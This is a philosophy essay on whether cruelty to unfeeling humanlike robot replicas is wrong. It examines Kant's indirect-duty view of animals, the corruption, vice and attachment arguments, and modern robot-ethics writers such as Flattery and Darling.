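# Indirect duties toward humanlike replicas: cruelty, character and the people attached to them

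## Humanlike replicas, moral standing and two kinds of duty

A humanlike replica is a machine or program that resembles a person in looks, speech or behaviour, whether or not it copies anyone in particular. Philosophers disagree about whether such a thing could ever feel anything. Several writers on robot ethics think that even if it could not, people should not treat it however they like. They hold that people have indirect duties, meaning duties that concern the replica but that people owe to someone else or to themselves. The idea is older than robots, and discussions of it usually start with Kant's remark about a man who has his old dog shot.

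One example will serve throughout. Anna has died, and a firm has built machines that look, talk and act like her but feel nothing. Her brother Ben lives with one of them and loves it. Carl, a stranger who never met Anna, owns another. He beats it in private, for pleasure, as it screams and begs him to stop. Both men know that the machines feel nothing. Carl is damaging only his own property.

Companies already sell or plan to sell machines similar to the one in the example. In July 2026 the Chinese manufacturer UBTech launched the U1, a companion robot with silicone skin, as Chang (2026) reported in *UBTech launches lifelike humanoid robots built for companionship in China*. The company envisions custom versions that recreate a person's face and voice, according to Mehrotra (2026) in *China's UBTech unveils eerily lifelike companion robots*. Ulanoff (2026), in *UBTech just introduced its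 first full-size Ultra-Bionic humanoid robot*, noted that one could eventually look like a lost loved one. Replicas without bodies already exist. CBS News' *AI companies are creating "generative ghosts" of deceased loved ones* describes startups that build simulations of the dead from their emails, photos and voice recordings. Marr (2026), in *Would You Bring A Dead Loved One Back As An AI Robot?*, worries that such a robot could interfere with grief, and that a firm could copy someone who never agreed to it. Those are reasons to doubt whether the machines should be built at all, but Carl's machine already exists, and the only issue is what he does with it.

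### Sentience and moral standing

Sentience is the capacity to have pleasant or unpleasant experiences. In the chapter *Moral Status*, DeGrazia and Millum include among these experiences bodily sensations such as pain and nausea, emotions such as fear and delight, and moods such as irritability. A creature that could feel only pain would still be sentient. Sentience in this sense is one kind of consciousness, and philosophers commonly explain consciousness by saying that there is something it is like to be a conscious being.

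A being has moral standing when it matters morally for its own sake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* notes that many authors call this "moral status". Someone who mistreats a being with moral standing does wrong and also wrongs that being, but an act can be wrong without wronging the thing mistreated. In De Kenessey's (2019) example, a person who gleefully stamps on a sand castle that someone else has built with care wrongs the builder, although only the castle is damaged.

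On DeGrazia and Millum's definition, X has moral standing if and only if moral agents have obligations about how they treat X, and have those obligations for X's sake. A neighbour's car meets the first condition, because there are many ways we ought not to treat it, but it fails the second because we don't have those obligations for the car's sake.

DeGrazia and Millum explain this failure in terms of interests. A being has an interest when events can turn out better or worse for it from its own point of view. Only a conscious being has a point of view, and so, they argue, all and only sentient beings have moral standing. Feinberg (1974), in *The Rights of Animals and Unborn Generations*, similarly argued that "a mere thing, however valuable to others, has no good of its own." His example was the Taj Mahal. Its custodians may have a duty to maintain it, and people would lose something of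 great value if they let it decay, but the custodians cannot help it, hurt it or act for its welfare.

### Duties to a being and duties regarding it

Suppose Ben has borrowed a painting from a neighbour and has to keep it out of the sun and away from the stove. His duty concerns the painting, but he owes it to the neighbour. If he carelessly ruins the painting, he owes her an apology. If she tells him he may burn it, his duty to her ends, although nothing about the painting has changed.

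Ben therefore has a duty regarding the painting and a duty to the neighbour. Feinberg used these two prepositions to mark the difference, because people may have duties regarding rocks, buildings or lawns without having duties to them. Sebo (2005), in *A Critique of the Kantian Theory of Indirect Moral Duties to Animals*, notes that such duties can depend on whether anyone happens to value the object. People must not smudge paintings or pull the heads off teddy bears, because these things have value to people who have rights, so an object can gain or lose this protection as people start or stop caring about it.

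Svoboda's *A Reconsideration of Indirect Duties Regarding Non-Human Organisms* defines both kinds of duty. An agent A has a direct duty to an entity E if and only if A morally owes something to E itself. A has an indirect duty regarding an entity E₁ if and only if A has a direct duty to some entity Eₙ, and that duty requires something of A that pertains to E₁. In the example of the borrowed painting, A is Ben, E₁ is the painting and Eₙ is the neighbour. Every indirect duty therefore rests on a direct one, so anyone who asserts an indirect duty should be able to name the person to whom the direct duty is owed. That person may be the agent. If Carl owes it to himself to become a better man, and beating machines makes him a worse one, then he has an indirect duty regarding the machines that he owes to himself.

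An indirect duty can be a serious one. A climber's partner has a duty not to cut the rope, and although that duty is owed to the climber and only regards the rope, it is about as serious as duties get. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that one cannot infer that a thing has standing, or how much, merely from how wrong it is to treat it in a certain way. So even if Carl's conduct were very wrong, this alone would not show that he had wronged the machine.

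### What the assumption about the replica rules out

The replicas of Anna are assumed to have no experiences and no interests. These are two separate assumptions because some philosophers would not automatically infer the second from the first. Feinberg builds interests out of what he calls conations, which include conscious wishes but also unconscious drives, aims and goals. A replica that returns to its charger whenever its battery runs low might seem to have an aim. DeGrazia and Millum would not call this a desire, since on their account wanting something involves a tendency to feel satisfaction on getting it and frustration on missing it. The assumption that the replicas have no interests settles the question, so nothing that happens to the machine is good or bad for it.

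So Carl does not hurt the machine, and its pleas do not express a wish that he is ignoring. Nor can anyone object that he is taking a risk because the machine might turn out to feel something. The long dispute over whether machines could be conscious does not matter here, and neither do theories on which a machine's behaviour or relationships are enough to give it moral standing. In *The Kant-Inspired Indirect Argument for Non-Sentient Robot Rights*, Flattery places a third position alongside those of optimists and pessimists about robot minds. Someone who holds it can be thoroughly pessimistic about robot consciousness and still think that people have reason to treat some robots, in some respects, as if they had moral standing.

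Cruelty ordinarily requires a victim who suffers. In this report, cruelty to a replica means treatment that would be cruel if the replica could feel it. Flattery similarly stipulates what it means to treat robots "badly".

DeGrazia and Millum argue for the moral standing of animals with a case in which someone beats a wild bird to death for no reason. Nobody owns the bird, and nobody will ever find out, so there are no onlookers to upset. The act is still plainly wrong, and they conclude that the only adequate explanation is that the bird itself has moral standing. Carl's beatings are also secret and gratuitous, and they violate no one's property rights. But the assumption that the replica lacks moral standing rules out the same explanation, so anyone who thinks that Carl acts wrongly has to find the reason in Carl or in other people.

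### Three arguments about Ben and Carl

According to the corruption argument, cruelty to replicas is wrong because it makes the agent more likely to treat people badly. The argument depends on beating the machine making Carl more willing to hurt people afterwards, or slower to pity them.

According to the vice argument, cruelty to replicas is wrong because it expresses a bad character, whatever its consequences. The argument applies to Carl because, during the beating, he enjoys the sight and sound of what looks like a woman in pain.

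According to the attachment argument, cruelty to a replica is wrong because it hurts or disrespects people who care about the replica. The argument depends on the fact that Ben loves his machine and loved the sister whose face it has, and on some connection between those feelings and what a person like Carl does.

Small changes to the story show that the three arguments depend on different facts. Suppose that Carl is an engineer who strikes the machine to test its joints and takes no pleasure in it. The vice argument then no longer applies, though one could still ask whether a year of such work would harden him. Or suppose that Carl enjoys striking the machine but is stranded alone with it for the rest of his life. The corruption argument no longer applies because there is nobody left for him to treat badly, but the vice argument still does because he enjoys it as much as before. If Ben had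 died before Anna and no one alive remembered her, only the attachment argument would no longer apply.

The arguments also differ over whom Carl owes his restraint to. Under the corruption argument, he owes it to the people he might later harm, and under the attachment argument, to Ben and anyone in Ben's position. The vice argument is harder to fit into Svoboda's scheme. If people have duties to themselves to be decent, Carl owes it to himself. A philosopher who does not believe in duties to oneself would have to call Carl's conduct a fault of character that breaks no duty to anyone.

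People once used two of these ideas to explain laws against cruelty to animals. Feinberg recounts that in the nineteenth century such laws were commonly thought to protect human beings, by stopping the growth of cruel habits that might later threaten them. In 1963 the law professor Louis Schwartz wrote that the laws were meant to protect the feelings of people who identify with a tortured dog or horse. Feinberg found that explanation contrived and thought it far more natural to suppose that the laws exist to spare animals suffering. He added that people would hardly have such feelings unless they believed that animals deserved protection for their own sakes. Ben and Carl's situation is different because both know that there is no suffering to prevent.

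### Why a close human likeness might matter

Flattery's version of the corruption argument applies to robots that look and behave like sentient beings, such as robot dogs, but not to washing machines or the robots on car assembly lines. Among the robots it covers, the degree of likeness may matter morally. Flattery quotes the philosopher Susan Anderson, who holds that Kant's argument about animals becomes stronger the more a machine functions or looks like a human being.

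The underlying idea concerns moral reactions, which are spontaneous responses such as pity, guilt or reluctance to harm. People may have them without believing that the thing can suffer. Flattery suggests that social robots trigger some of the same dispositions that people have toward one another, and that designers often intend this. A robot dog that yelps and limps can draw the response people have to an injured animal. A replica of Anna pleads in sentences and its face crumples, and people recognise distress in each other by these signs. If Carl gets used to ignoring them in the replica, he is getting used to ignoring the signs that a person in trouble would give him. Someone hardened by kicking robot dogs would still have to carry that hardness over from dogs to people. Toys resemble a person in distress even less, because most do nothing when struck and the player has to imagine the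 cries.

A replica's likeness to a human matters to the vice argument because it affects what the agent enjoys. A man who enjoys punching a teddy bear may be thinking only of the punching. Carl could hardly claim the same, because the replica in front of him has a humanlike face.

Human likeness as such counts for less in the attachment argument. Sebo observes that if the only wrong in pulling the head off a kitten were the harm to someone who cares about the kitten, it would be no worse than pulling the head off a teddy bear. Judged by that kind of harm alone, a child's old toy rabbit could call for more care than an expensive android that nobody likes. Likeness to one particular person could make a difference, though. Ben loved Anna before any of the machines existed, and every machine with her face has some connection to that love, including the one in Carl's house. A second toy rabbit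 from the same factory has no such connection to the child's love for the first.

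## Kant on cruelty to animals, and whether it fits replicas

Immanuel Kant (1724–1804) thought that people owe nothing to animals but that cruelty to them is still wrong. Writers on robots return to him because he forbade a way of treating something without granting it moral standing. Whether this helps with Carl depends on why Kant denied animals moral standing and what he thought cruelty to them damages.

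### Duties only to rational beings

In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant sorts everything into persons and things. Persons are rational beings, and nobody may treat them merely as means to an end. Things have only relative worth, as means, and Kant counts animals among them. Korsgaard (2004), in *Fellow Creatures*, distinguishes rationality in Kant's sense from intelligence with the example of a puppy that meets a porcupine and avoids porcupines from then on. The puppy is intelligent because it learns, but a rational being can also notice that it is inclined to act in some way and ask whether it should. To find out, Kant thinks, it asks whether it could will that everyone act on the same principle. If it could not, it lays down a law against acting that way, for itself and every other rational being. Kant therefore describes rational beings as having legislative wills.

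Kant applies this to animals in section 16 of the *Doctrine of Virtue*, the second part of his *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797). He writes that a human being has duties only to human beings, because "his duty to any subject is moral constraint by that subject's will." On this view, I have a duty to someone when their will constrains mine through a law we share. Only a being with a legislative will can constrain me like this. Animals have no such will, so I have no duties to them.

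Korsgaard points out that Kant's argument starts from who can place whom under an obligation, not from how valuable anyone is, and infers from this who counts as an end in itself. In this argument, Kant therefore never considers an animal's pain as a possible ground for a duty to the animal. Replicas are excluded at the same step. A replica can say "you must not do this to me", but assuming it has no moral standing, its words do not bind Carl in the way a person's refusal would.

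### The old dog and the amphiboly

The remark about the dog comes from Kant's *Lectures on Ethics*, which survive as students' notes from his courses. A man has his dog shot because it can no longer earn its keep. He breaches no duty to the dog, Kant said, but he does damage to his own kindness and humanity, and his duties to other people require him to use both. Kant compared the dog's years of service to those of a faithful servant, who deserves a reward. A master who keeps the dog until it dies is therefore practising conduct that he owes to human beings.

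Kant backed this up with stories. He pointed to William Hogarth's engravings *The Four Stages of Cruelty* (1751), in which Tom Nero goes from tormenting animals to murder, as *Brutalisation Argument*, a reference page from the German bioethics centre DRZE, recounts. He believed that England kept butchers off juries because their trade had hardened them to death. He told his students that the philosopher Leibniz, after studying a tiny worm, carefully put it back on its leaf. He also said that we can judge a man's heart by how he treats animals. This differs from saying that cruelty hardens people, because cruelty to a dog could be a symptom of long-standing hardness without making the man any harder.

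Kant published his own statement of the view in 1797. In section 17 he writes that violent and cruel treatment of animals is opposed to a human being's duty to himself, because "it dulls his shared feeling of their suffering" and gradually destroys a natural tendency that is "very serviceable to morality" in our dealings with others. On this basis, he says people may kill animals, but quickly and without pain, and may make them work, but not beyond their strength. They must not perform agonising experiments out of mere curiosity when they could reach the same end another way. They should even be grateful to an old horse or dog, as if it were a member of the household. According to Müller's *Kantianism for Animals* (2022), the German word for such members, *Hausgenossen*, is less warm than the translation, because it referred to the lowest class of farm labourers, who owned neither house nor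 land and to whom the village owed almost nothing.

We owe this restraint to humanity according to the lecture notes, but to ourselves according to the published book. Timmermann (2005), in *When the Tail Wags the Dog*, attributes the difference to loose terminology in the notes and thinks Kant probably spoke of duties to oneself in his lectures too.

Kant knew that someone who looks after an old dog usually thinks he owes this care to the dog. Kant calls the mistake an "amphiboly", a confusion in which a person takes a duty regarding something for a duty to it. As Müller explains the term, the owner is right that he should look after the dog and wrong only about whom he owes this duty to. The owner can read section 16, agree with it, and still feel that he owes something to the dog. A man who wants to apologise to a machine after knocking it over might be in the same position.

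### Two readings of what cruelty damages

On the most familiar reading of these passages, which Svoboda calls the orthodox interpretation, cruelty to animals is wrong only because it makes us more likely to wrong people. This is the corruption argument, applied to animals instead of replicas. On the other reading, everyone has a duty to himself to preserve the feelings that serve morality, including sympathy. A person who dulls his sympathy through cruelty breaches that duty even if no human being ever comes to harm. If Carl were stranded for life with only a herd of goats, tormenting them would be wrong only on the second reading.

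One of Svoboda's several arguments against the first reading is textual. Kant writes that a person "has a duty to refrain" from cruelty, that needless torment in experiments is "to be abhorred", and, in the lectures, that tormenting animals is "demeaning to ourselves". These are words for obligations, but Svoboda argues that the first reading would entitle Kant only to give advice. He cites Kant's example of a benefactor who is cold by temperament and indifferent to other people's suffering, but helps them because it is his duty. If such a man can do everything he owes to others, nobody strictly needs sympathy to do so. On the first reading, then, someone who blunts his sympathy by being cruel to animals makes his duties harder to fulfil, which is unwise, but he has not yet failed in any of them.

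Svoboda also describes a "principled anthropocentrist", a man who has trained himself to distinguish sharply between humans and animals, is convinced that harm to animals does not matter, and tortures kittens for fun. He has absorbed the distinction so thoroughly that torturing kittens does not affect how he treats people. On the first reading, he has no moral reason to stop. Svoboda thinks he plainly has one, and most readers will agree.

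In place of this reading, Svoboda offers an argument from what Kant calls moral perfection. Each of us has a direct duty to himself to strive to develop virtuous dispositions. Acts that erode a virtue or develop a vice are inconsistent with that aim, and so impermissible. Anyone who knowingly causes unnecessary harm to an animal or plant does one or the other. Harm is unnecessary, in Svoboda's sense, if it serves a trivial end or if some reasonable and less harmful means would have served as well. So we have a duty to ourselves not to cause such harm, which gives even the anthropocentrist a reason not to harm the kittens.

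The second reading is the better interpretation of the 1797 text. Müller, who disagrees with Kant's conclusion, also reads section 17 as saying that we ought to keep ourselves in good moral condition whether or not we will ever need our sympathy. He concedes that the lecture notes report Kant as claiming that cruelty to animals leads to cruelty to people. But Svoboda and Müller understand sympathy somewhat differently. Svoboda thinks the dispositions that cruelty erodes are virtues and that having them is part of being a good person, which brings him close to Aristotelian virtue ethics. Müller thinks sympathy is a natural aid to doing one's duty and has to be maintained. Kant's word "serviceable" fits Müller's account better.

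The second reading still depends on psychology. The first reading needs two causal claims, that cruelty dulls sympathy and that people with dulled sympathy treat others worse, while the second needs only the claim that cruelty dulls sympathy. Timmermann stresses this dependence by comparing an indirect duty to the duty to write a cheque when a cheque is the only way to repay a debt. Writing it is good only because it settles the debt. Likewise, for Kant, treating animals decently is only a means of looking after one's own moral health, and there would be no duty to do so if failing to do it did no damage. Timmermann cites the philosopher Allen Wood, who asked what would follow if torturing puppies and kittens happened to make us kinder to people, perhaps by venting our aggression. Kant's argument would then apparently make the torture a duty. The second reading faces the same difficulty,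 because one can equally imagine that venting aggression keeps a person's sympathy from dulling.

The anthropocentrist also doubts Svoboda's claim that torturing kittens erodes the man's benevolence even though his conduct towards people stays the same. If his feelings towards people stay the same too, it is hard to say what has eroded. Perhaps he was never benevolent towards kittens, and the torture displays a defect he already had. Carl could similarly describe himself as someone who has simply learned to tell people from machines.

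### Korsgaard and Müller on the exclusion of animals

Korsgaard accepts much of Kant's account of obligation but denies that it excludes animals. In her view, he conflates two ideas of an end in itself: a being that can help to make moral law, and a being whose claims that law has to recognise. Kant separated the two in his political philosophy, where he spoke of "passive citizens", among them women, children and servants, whom the law protects although they have no vote. Korsgaard imagines a state in which only men vote, and they pass a law guaranteeing free speech to everyone. A woman there had no part in making the law, but it gives her a claim against any man who tries to silence her. In the same way, rational beings could make a moral law that protects animals.

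Korsgaard also thinks they have a reason to make it. When we demand that others not torture or injure us, we are protecting our animal nature as well as our freedom to choose. Autonomy lets us make the demand, but it is not what the demand is about. If we claim protection for our own animal nature, we should extend it to other animals. This repair of Kant's theory does not protect replicas. Korsgaard says that rust and bad petrol are bad for a car in a sense, but they are not really bad for the car itself, because it exists to serve us. On the assumptions made here, a replica of Anna is like the car.

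Müller's objections are more hostile. He argues that the amphiboly is incoherent, because for Kant a duty to a non-rational being is a contradiction in terms, and nothing can look like a contradiction in terms. A square seen from an angle can look like a trapezoid but not like a four-sided triangle. So if our duty to ourselves can look like a duty to a dog, duties to dogs must at least make sense. One could answer that we imagine the dog as a rational being when we feel bound to it, but Müller replies that he does not. The idea that we imagine a rational being is much more plausible for replicas. Carl's machine begs him in complete sentences, and someone who felt he owed it something could very well be responding to it as if it were a rational being. Kant's diagnosis of the mistake may therefore fit talking machines better than it fits animals.

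Müller also objects that Kant permits far too much indifference. Kant's argument applies only where someone perceives suffering, so it hardly applies to people who buy meat and never see a slaughterhouse, or to slaughterhouse workers who regret the killing and take no pleasure in it. This is a serious fault in an account of animals, because unseen suffering is as bad as any other. It isn't a fault in an account of replicas, because nothing bad happens to unsold machines when a factory crushes a thousand of them behind closed doors.

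*Does Beast Suffering Count for Kant* (2014) quotes Arthur Schopenhauer's charge that genuine morality is "outraged" by Kant's classing of animals as things. Schopenhauer also complained, in a passage that Müller quotes, that Kant would have us pity animals only for practice, as a "pathological phantom" on which to train our sympathy with human beings. That phrase is a grotesque description of a dog but a nearly accurate one of a replica.

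Wilson (2023) defends Kant in *Kant, anthropocentrism, and animal welfare*, arguing that a human-centred theory need not be callous and that Kant still has a basis for protecting animals. Sargentis, in *Kant on our duties regarding animals*, thinks that adding direct duties to animals would violate basic principles of Kant's theory. The case of Carl does not require settling this, because Korsgaard and Müller object that Kant denied moral standing to creatures that have a good of their own, and a replica has none.

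### Sympathy where nothing suffers

Kant's argument is hard to apply to replicas mainly because of the wording of section 17. He says that cruelty dulls a person's shared feeling of the animals' suffering, but a replica does not suffer, so there is no such feeling to dull.

Broadie and Pybus argued in *Kant's Treatment of Animals* that if using animals as means leads us to use people as means, then using anything as a means should have the same effect, since Kant has no relevant feature by which to set animals apart from other things. Müller answers that Kant condemned cruelty and ingratitude but never objected to use as such. He adds that animals do differ from things like rocks and cars, because they can feel pleasure and pain, which makes them proper objects of sympathy. This answer works for dogs, but it groups Carl's machine with the rocks and cars, because a replica can't feel pleasure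 or pain. Anyone who wants to extend section 17 to replicas needs another way to separate them from ordinary things, and the obvious candidate is their likeness to people. Kate Darling and Flattery rely on that likeness in their modern versions of the argument.

Whether likeness is enough depends on how sympathy works. Müller describes the duty to cultivate sympathy as a duty to preserve two connections, one between perceiving someone's suffering and feeling bad about it, and another between feeling bad and intending to help. Cruelty and habitual indifference weaken them. If the first connection starts from what a person believes, beating the machine dulls Carl's sympathy no more than chopping wood would, because he believes that nothing in the room is suffering. If it starts from signs of suffering, such as a scream or a crumpled face, the machine sets off his sympathy whatever he believes,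 and each evening he either overrides it or learns to enjoy what set it off. He would then be weakening the same connection that he needs with people.

Kant's view of the emotions favours the second possibility. Korsgaard criticises him for treating pleasure, pain and the emotions as something like brute tastes. She prefers Aristotle's view, on which sympathy can be a way of perceiving reasons. If she is right, a man who knows that he faces a machine has no reasons to perceive, and his coldness towards it need not be a failure of perception. A brute taste, however, can respond to an imitation, as a taste for sugar responds to sweetener, so Kant's cruder psychology makes the transfer easier.

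One of Müller's examples supports the same conclusion, although he uses it against Kant. The face of a panting, panicking cat can look like a delighted human smile. An owner who misreads it keeps taking the cat on car rides and shares in a joy that does not exist. Müller argues that Kant cannot object, because the expression would mean joy on a human face and so the rides do cultivate the owner's sympathy. If a mere appearance of joy can strengthen sympathy, a mere appearance of pain should be able to weaken it. But the owner is deceived and Carl is not, so the example leaves open whether appearances also affect the sympathy of someone who knows they are only appearances.

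Extending Kant's argument to replicas requires two findings that he did not need for animals. People would have to show moral reactions to machines they know to be unfeeling, and suppressing those reactions would have to blunt their reactions to people. There is some reason to think that people do react this way to machines, since they pity characters in films while knowing that the actors are unhurt. However, audiences watch a great deal of pretended suffering without obviously caring less about real suffering. Kant supplies no evidence either way, and his examples of the dog, the butchers and the engravings all involve creatures that really die.

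Svoboda's version of the argument does not avoid this. His principle concerns unnecessary harm to an organism, and a replica is not an organism and cannot be harmed in the relevant sense. Svoboda could extend the principle to conduct that merely looks harmful, but the new version would need its own defence. He recommends the original partly because it explains why cruelty to animals and wanton destruction of plants are problematic, and it is disputed whether Carl's conduct is problematic at all. Svoboda would also lose a good reply to critics who say that someone who spares animals for the sake of his own virtue is selfish. He answers that nobody can become benevolent without sincere concern for the well-being of others, but the machine has no well-being for Carl to be concerned about. If Carl restrains himself on Kantian grounds, he is looking after his own character and, indirectly, other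 people.

Wood's objection is much weaker when applied to replicas. Even if torturing kittens made us kinder, a duty to torture them would be monstrous because of what happens to the kittens. But if beating a replica every Friday made Carl gentler with everyone he met, it would be much less clear that he should stop, at least for any reason Kant gives.

### Crystals, plants and artefacts

Kant begins Section 17 by claiming that a propensity to wantonly destroy beautiful things in inanimate nature, such as crystal formations and plants, is opposed to a human being's duty to himself. The passage does not mention suffering. Kant writes that such destruction weakens a feeling that is not itself moral but prepares the way for morality, namely the disposition to love something "even apart from any intention to use it." Korsgaard suggests that this may dispose us to love people for their own sakes.

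This looks like a better basis for extending Kant's argument to replicas, because a crystal feels as little as they do. It also shows that the argument has a more general form than his remarks on animals suggest. We ought to preserve the feelings that help us to be moral. Treating a certain thing in a certain way weakens one of those feelings. So we ought not to treat it that way. The form of the argument doesn't depend on whether the thing can suffer, though the truth of the second premise may well.

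Taken literally, however, the passage does not cover Carl. Timmermann notes that Kant's lifeless examples are always products of nature, and that Kant never mentions an artefact as something we could have a duty not to destroy. Timmermann finds this curious and considers several explanations. Kant may have thought that destroying artefacts does no psychological harm to the person who does it. He may have preferred natural examples of beauty. Or he may have seen that an artefact has a maker, who deserves moral consideration and so complicates the case. Only the first explanation would exclude replicas altogether.

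Even if the passage does cover artefacts, it protects them only because they are beautiful. It would protect a beautiful vase as much as a replica of Anna, and it would not protect an ugly replica at all. The passage is also about destruction, and Carl does not want to destroy his machine, because he means to beat it again tomorrow. If its silicone skin springs back after every blow, he has destroyed nothing. The machine's screams would make no difference, although they are what disturbs us about the case. In his lectures, Kant also argues that we should not wreck lifeless things that someone else could still use, but this argument does not cover Carl's case either, because the machine still works after the beating.

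The idea of loving something apart from its use does fit Ben. He keeps his machine because it is like Anna, and he would probably keep it even if it stopped working. This gives Ben a reason not to throw away his own machine lightly, but it has no bearing on what Carl does to another machine.

### An inconclusive case

In *Kantianism and the Problem of Child Sex Robots*, Gordon and Nyholm ask whether Kant's principles condemn the use of such robots, and conclude that the principles give no clear answer. The robots are not persons, so a user violates no duty to them. The objection that users would become more dangerous to real children depends on effects that research has not established. The argument that a user degrades the humanity in his own person belongs to a part of Kant's sexual ethics that most Kantians today reject. The argument that the practice degrades children as a group depends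 on which practices people regard as degrading, and Kant's ethics does not usually rest on such attitudes.

Their result gives reason to doubt that citing Kant can settle Carl's case, because most people feel more certain about those machines than about Carl's. But it does not rule out the second reading of section 17. Gordon and Nyholm treat the comparison with animals mainly as a prediction about how users will behave towards children. On the second reading, a user would breach a duty to himself as soon as his sympathy began to weaken, before he had done anything to anyone. To apply that reading, one would need to know how such machines affect their users' feelings, and the users' later conduct could show this only in part.

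## The argument that cruelty to replicas leads to cruelty to people

Most robot ethicists who borrow from Kant rely on the more familiar reading of him, and therefore on the corruption argument. If the argument works, Carl should stop beating his machine for the sake of the people he might later hurt. The argument is attractive because nearly everyone accepts its starting point, that we should not hurt people. Its weakness is that it also depends on the prediction that beating the machine will make Carl more likely to hurt them.

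### From Asimov's bullies to companion robots

In *Asimov's "Three Laws of Robotics" and Machine Metaethics*, the philosopher Susan Anderson took her example from Isaac Asimov's story "The Bicentennial Man". Its hero, Andrew, is a robot that has to follow Asimov's Three Laws: it may not harm human beings, it must obey them unless this would cause such harm, and it must protect itself unless this conflicts with its other duties. Some bullies order Andrew to take off his clothes and then dismantle himself. He has to obey, and he cannot fight back because he might hurt them. A man then comes to his rescue.

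Anderson takes the insult as an example of what Kant feared, because the bullies have gone from mistreating a robot to mistreating a human being. She thinks Kant would have condemned the Three Laws for allowing them to mistreat the robot. Asimov's scene is fictional, but it would be weak support for the argument even if it had happened. Bullies like these might well have been rude to anyone who interfered with them, even if they had never met a robot. Their cruelty to the robot may have revealed their character without making it any worse.

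Anderson concludes that rules must require respectful treatment even of things without moral standing "if there is any chance" that people would otherwise treat each other worse. That condition is very easy to meet, since almost any habit has some chance of making people worse. She does not infer that we must treat such a machine like a person. Kant let people use animals for human ends, so on her reading we may make a machine serve us as long as we do not mistreat it. Ben could, for example, have his replica do the washing-up every night.

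Anderson also identifies an assumption that Kant leaves unstated, that the beings in question resemble humans in some significant way, as Kant's old dog resembles a faithful servant. She concludes that the argument becomes stronger the more a machine resembles a human being "in its functioning and/or appearance". A machine may have only one of these likenesses, as when a program without a body pleads as convincingly as a person. The replicas of Anna have both, so if Anderson is right, the argument applies to Carl about as strongly as it can apply to the owner of any machine. But likeness could only increase a carry-over of cruelty that already exists. If people who abuse crude robots do not become crueller, it takes a further argument to show that people who abuse lifelike ones do.

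In *Extending Legal Protection to Social Robots*, Kate Darling (2012) asked whether the law should protect social robots from abuse, somewhat as it protects animals. She wrote about products people could already buy, such as robotic dinosaurs and seals. One reason she offered for protecting them was the corruption argument. Parents who see a toddler kicking a robotic pet usually step in, partly to save an expensive toy but also because they worry that the child could easily equate kicking the robot with kicking a cat or another child. Darling suggests that even well-informed adults may subconsciously blur the difference between alive and lifelike enough to justify treating robotic companions as we treat our pets.

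The effects on the toddler and the adult need separate explanations. The toddler may not understand that the robot feels nothing, and so may learn a false lesson about cats. Carl does understand this, so if beating the machine changes him, it must do so despite that knowledge. David Levy, another writer on robots, worried about children who watch their parents hit a robot and conclude that hitting people is acceptable too. That worry cannot give Carl a reason to stop, because nobody sees him.

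Darling then cites Kant's view that "if we treat animals in inhumane ways, we become inhumane persons", and writes that this "logically extends" to robotic companions. The extension is less a matter of logic than she suggests, because it depends on people's psychology, and a person could react quite differently to hurting a dog and to damaging a machine. Darling also writes that our actions towards non-humans "reflect our morality", but this would be true even if those actions had no effect on us, so it isn't part of the corruption argument, which is about what we become.

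### Flattery's two premises

Flattery turned these suggestions into an explicit argument, which he calls the Indirect Robots Argument. In slightly different words, it runs as follows:

1. People who regularly mistreat robots that look and behave like sentient beings become more likely to mistreat human beings.
2. People ought to avoid whatever makes them more likely to mistreat human beings.
3. So people ought to avoid mistreating such robots.

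The first premise is an empirical claim about most people, and Flattery admits that he cannot adequately defend it. He assumes the second, which gives a moral reason that other reasons can outweigh. Neither premise is about what happens to the robot, so the argument does not require the robot to have moral standing.

The conclusion is slightly broader than the premises allow. The first premise concerns regular mistreatment, so it gives no reason to condemn someone who kicks a robot once in a temper and never does it again, unless single kicks tend to become habits. The premise also describes only most people, so Carl could reply that he is an exception. He may be, but he is poorly placed to know. People who are growing callous may well not notice, since noticing would take some of the sensitivity they are losing.

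Flattery thinks the argument also supports laws, or at least firm social norms, against mistreating such robots. Ordinary property law would not be enough, because it forbids Carl to smash a neighbour's car, or Ben's replica, but lets him smash whatever he owns. A law based on the corruption argument would cover his own machine too, just as animal cruelty laws apply to owners. Flattery points out that a community of strict Kantians could have passed those laws without believing that animals have any moral standing.

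### How suppressing pity might weaken it

Flattery argues that someone who regularly hurts humanlike machines will treat people worse, because the habit damages his moral reactions. Humanlike behaviour triggers these reactions, so someone who keeps hitting a screaming robot has to suppress them. If he does so regularly, they weaken or disappear. He needs the same reactions with people, because nobody has time to deliberate about every encounter that might matter morally. We usually stop hurting someone because they cry out, and only afterwards, if at all, do we think about why we should.

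Suppose that the machine's first scream made Carl wince, but by the fiftieth evening he hardly notices the screams. Some months later, a colleague begins to cry during an argument with him. The tears would once have made him stop, but now he carries on. Carl still thinks that people matter. According to Flattery, this can happen because he has worn down his aversion to causing or seeing suffering, even if he has not come to enjoy it.

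Flattery cites several studies and incidents in which people felt uneasy about harsh treatment of robots that they almost certainly knew to be unfeeling. These support the claim that humanlike behaviour triggers moral reactions, but they do not show that suppressing such a reaction weakens it, or that the weakening affects how people treat each other. Flattery acknowledges that he knows of no study showing a causal link between mistreating robots and mistreating humans.

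Suppression also may not always spread. Surgeons learn to cut into living people without flinching, yet we do not expect them to find it easier than anyone else to stab a neighbour. They seem to have learned to suppress the reaction in one setting, for one purpose. Carl might likewise have learned to ignore screams only when they come from the machine in his basement. But surgeons cut in order to help, and their colleagues and rules constantly remind them of that purpose. Carl has nothing similar, so the comparison shows only that a person can confine such a habit to one setting, and Carl may not have done so.

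The mechanism also fits some abusers better than others, because it requires someone to have a moral reaction and override it. An engineer who dislikes hearing the machine scream, but strikes it all day to test its joints, suppresses far more pity than a sadist who felt none. If suppressing pity does the damage, the engineer may be in more danger than Carl. Explaining Carl's case may require a different process, in which he comes to associate the sound of someone begging with pleasure. That would arguably be worse for the people around him, but it is an additional psychological claim, and evidence that people feel sorry for robots does not support it.

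### "But it feels nothing"

Some critics reply that robots do not suffer. Levy argues that animals can feel pain in ways that robots cannot, so the comparison with animals is no basis for giving robots rights. According to ViSmedia's *Robots Should not be Treated Like Animals*, Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio grant that robots resemble animals in several ways, including that people can train both and grow attached to both. But they think the capacity to suffer separates the two so sharply that arguments from one to the other are misleading.

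Flattery answers that the argument never depended on suffering, even when it was about animals. Kant accepted that dogs feel pain and still denied that we owe them anything. He was concerned with how a dog's pained behaviour affects the person who causes it. If a robot's behaviour affects that person in the same way, it makes no difference that the robot feels nothing. As Levy states it, the objection therefore works only against someone who thinks Carl is wronging the machine, which the corruption argument does not require.

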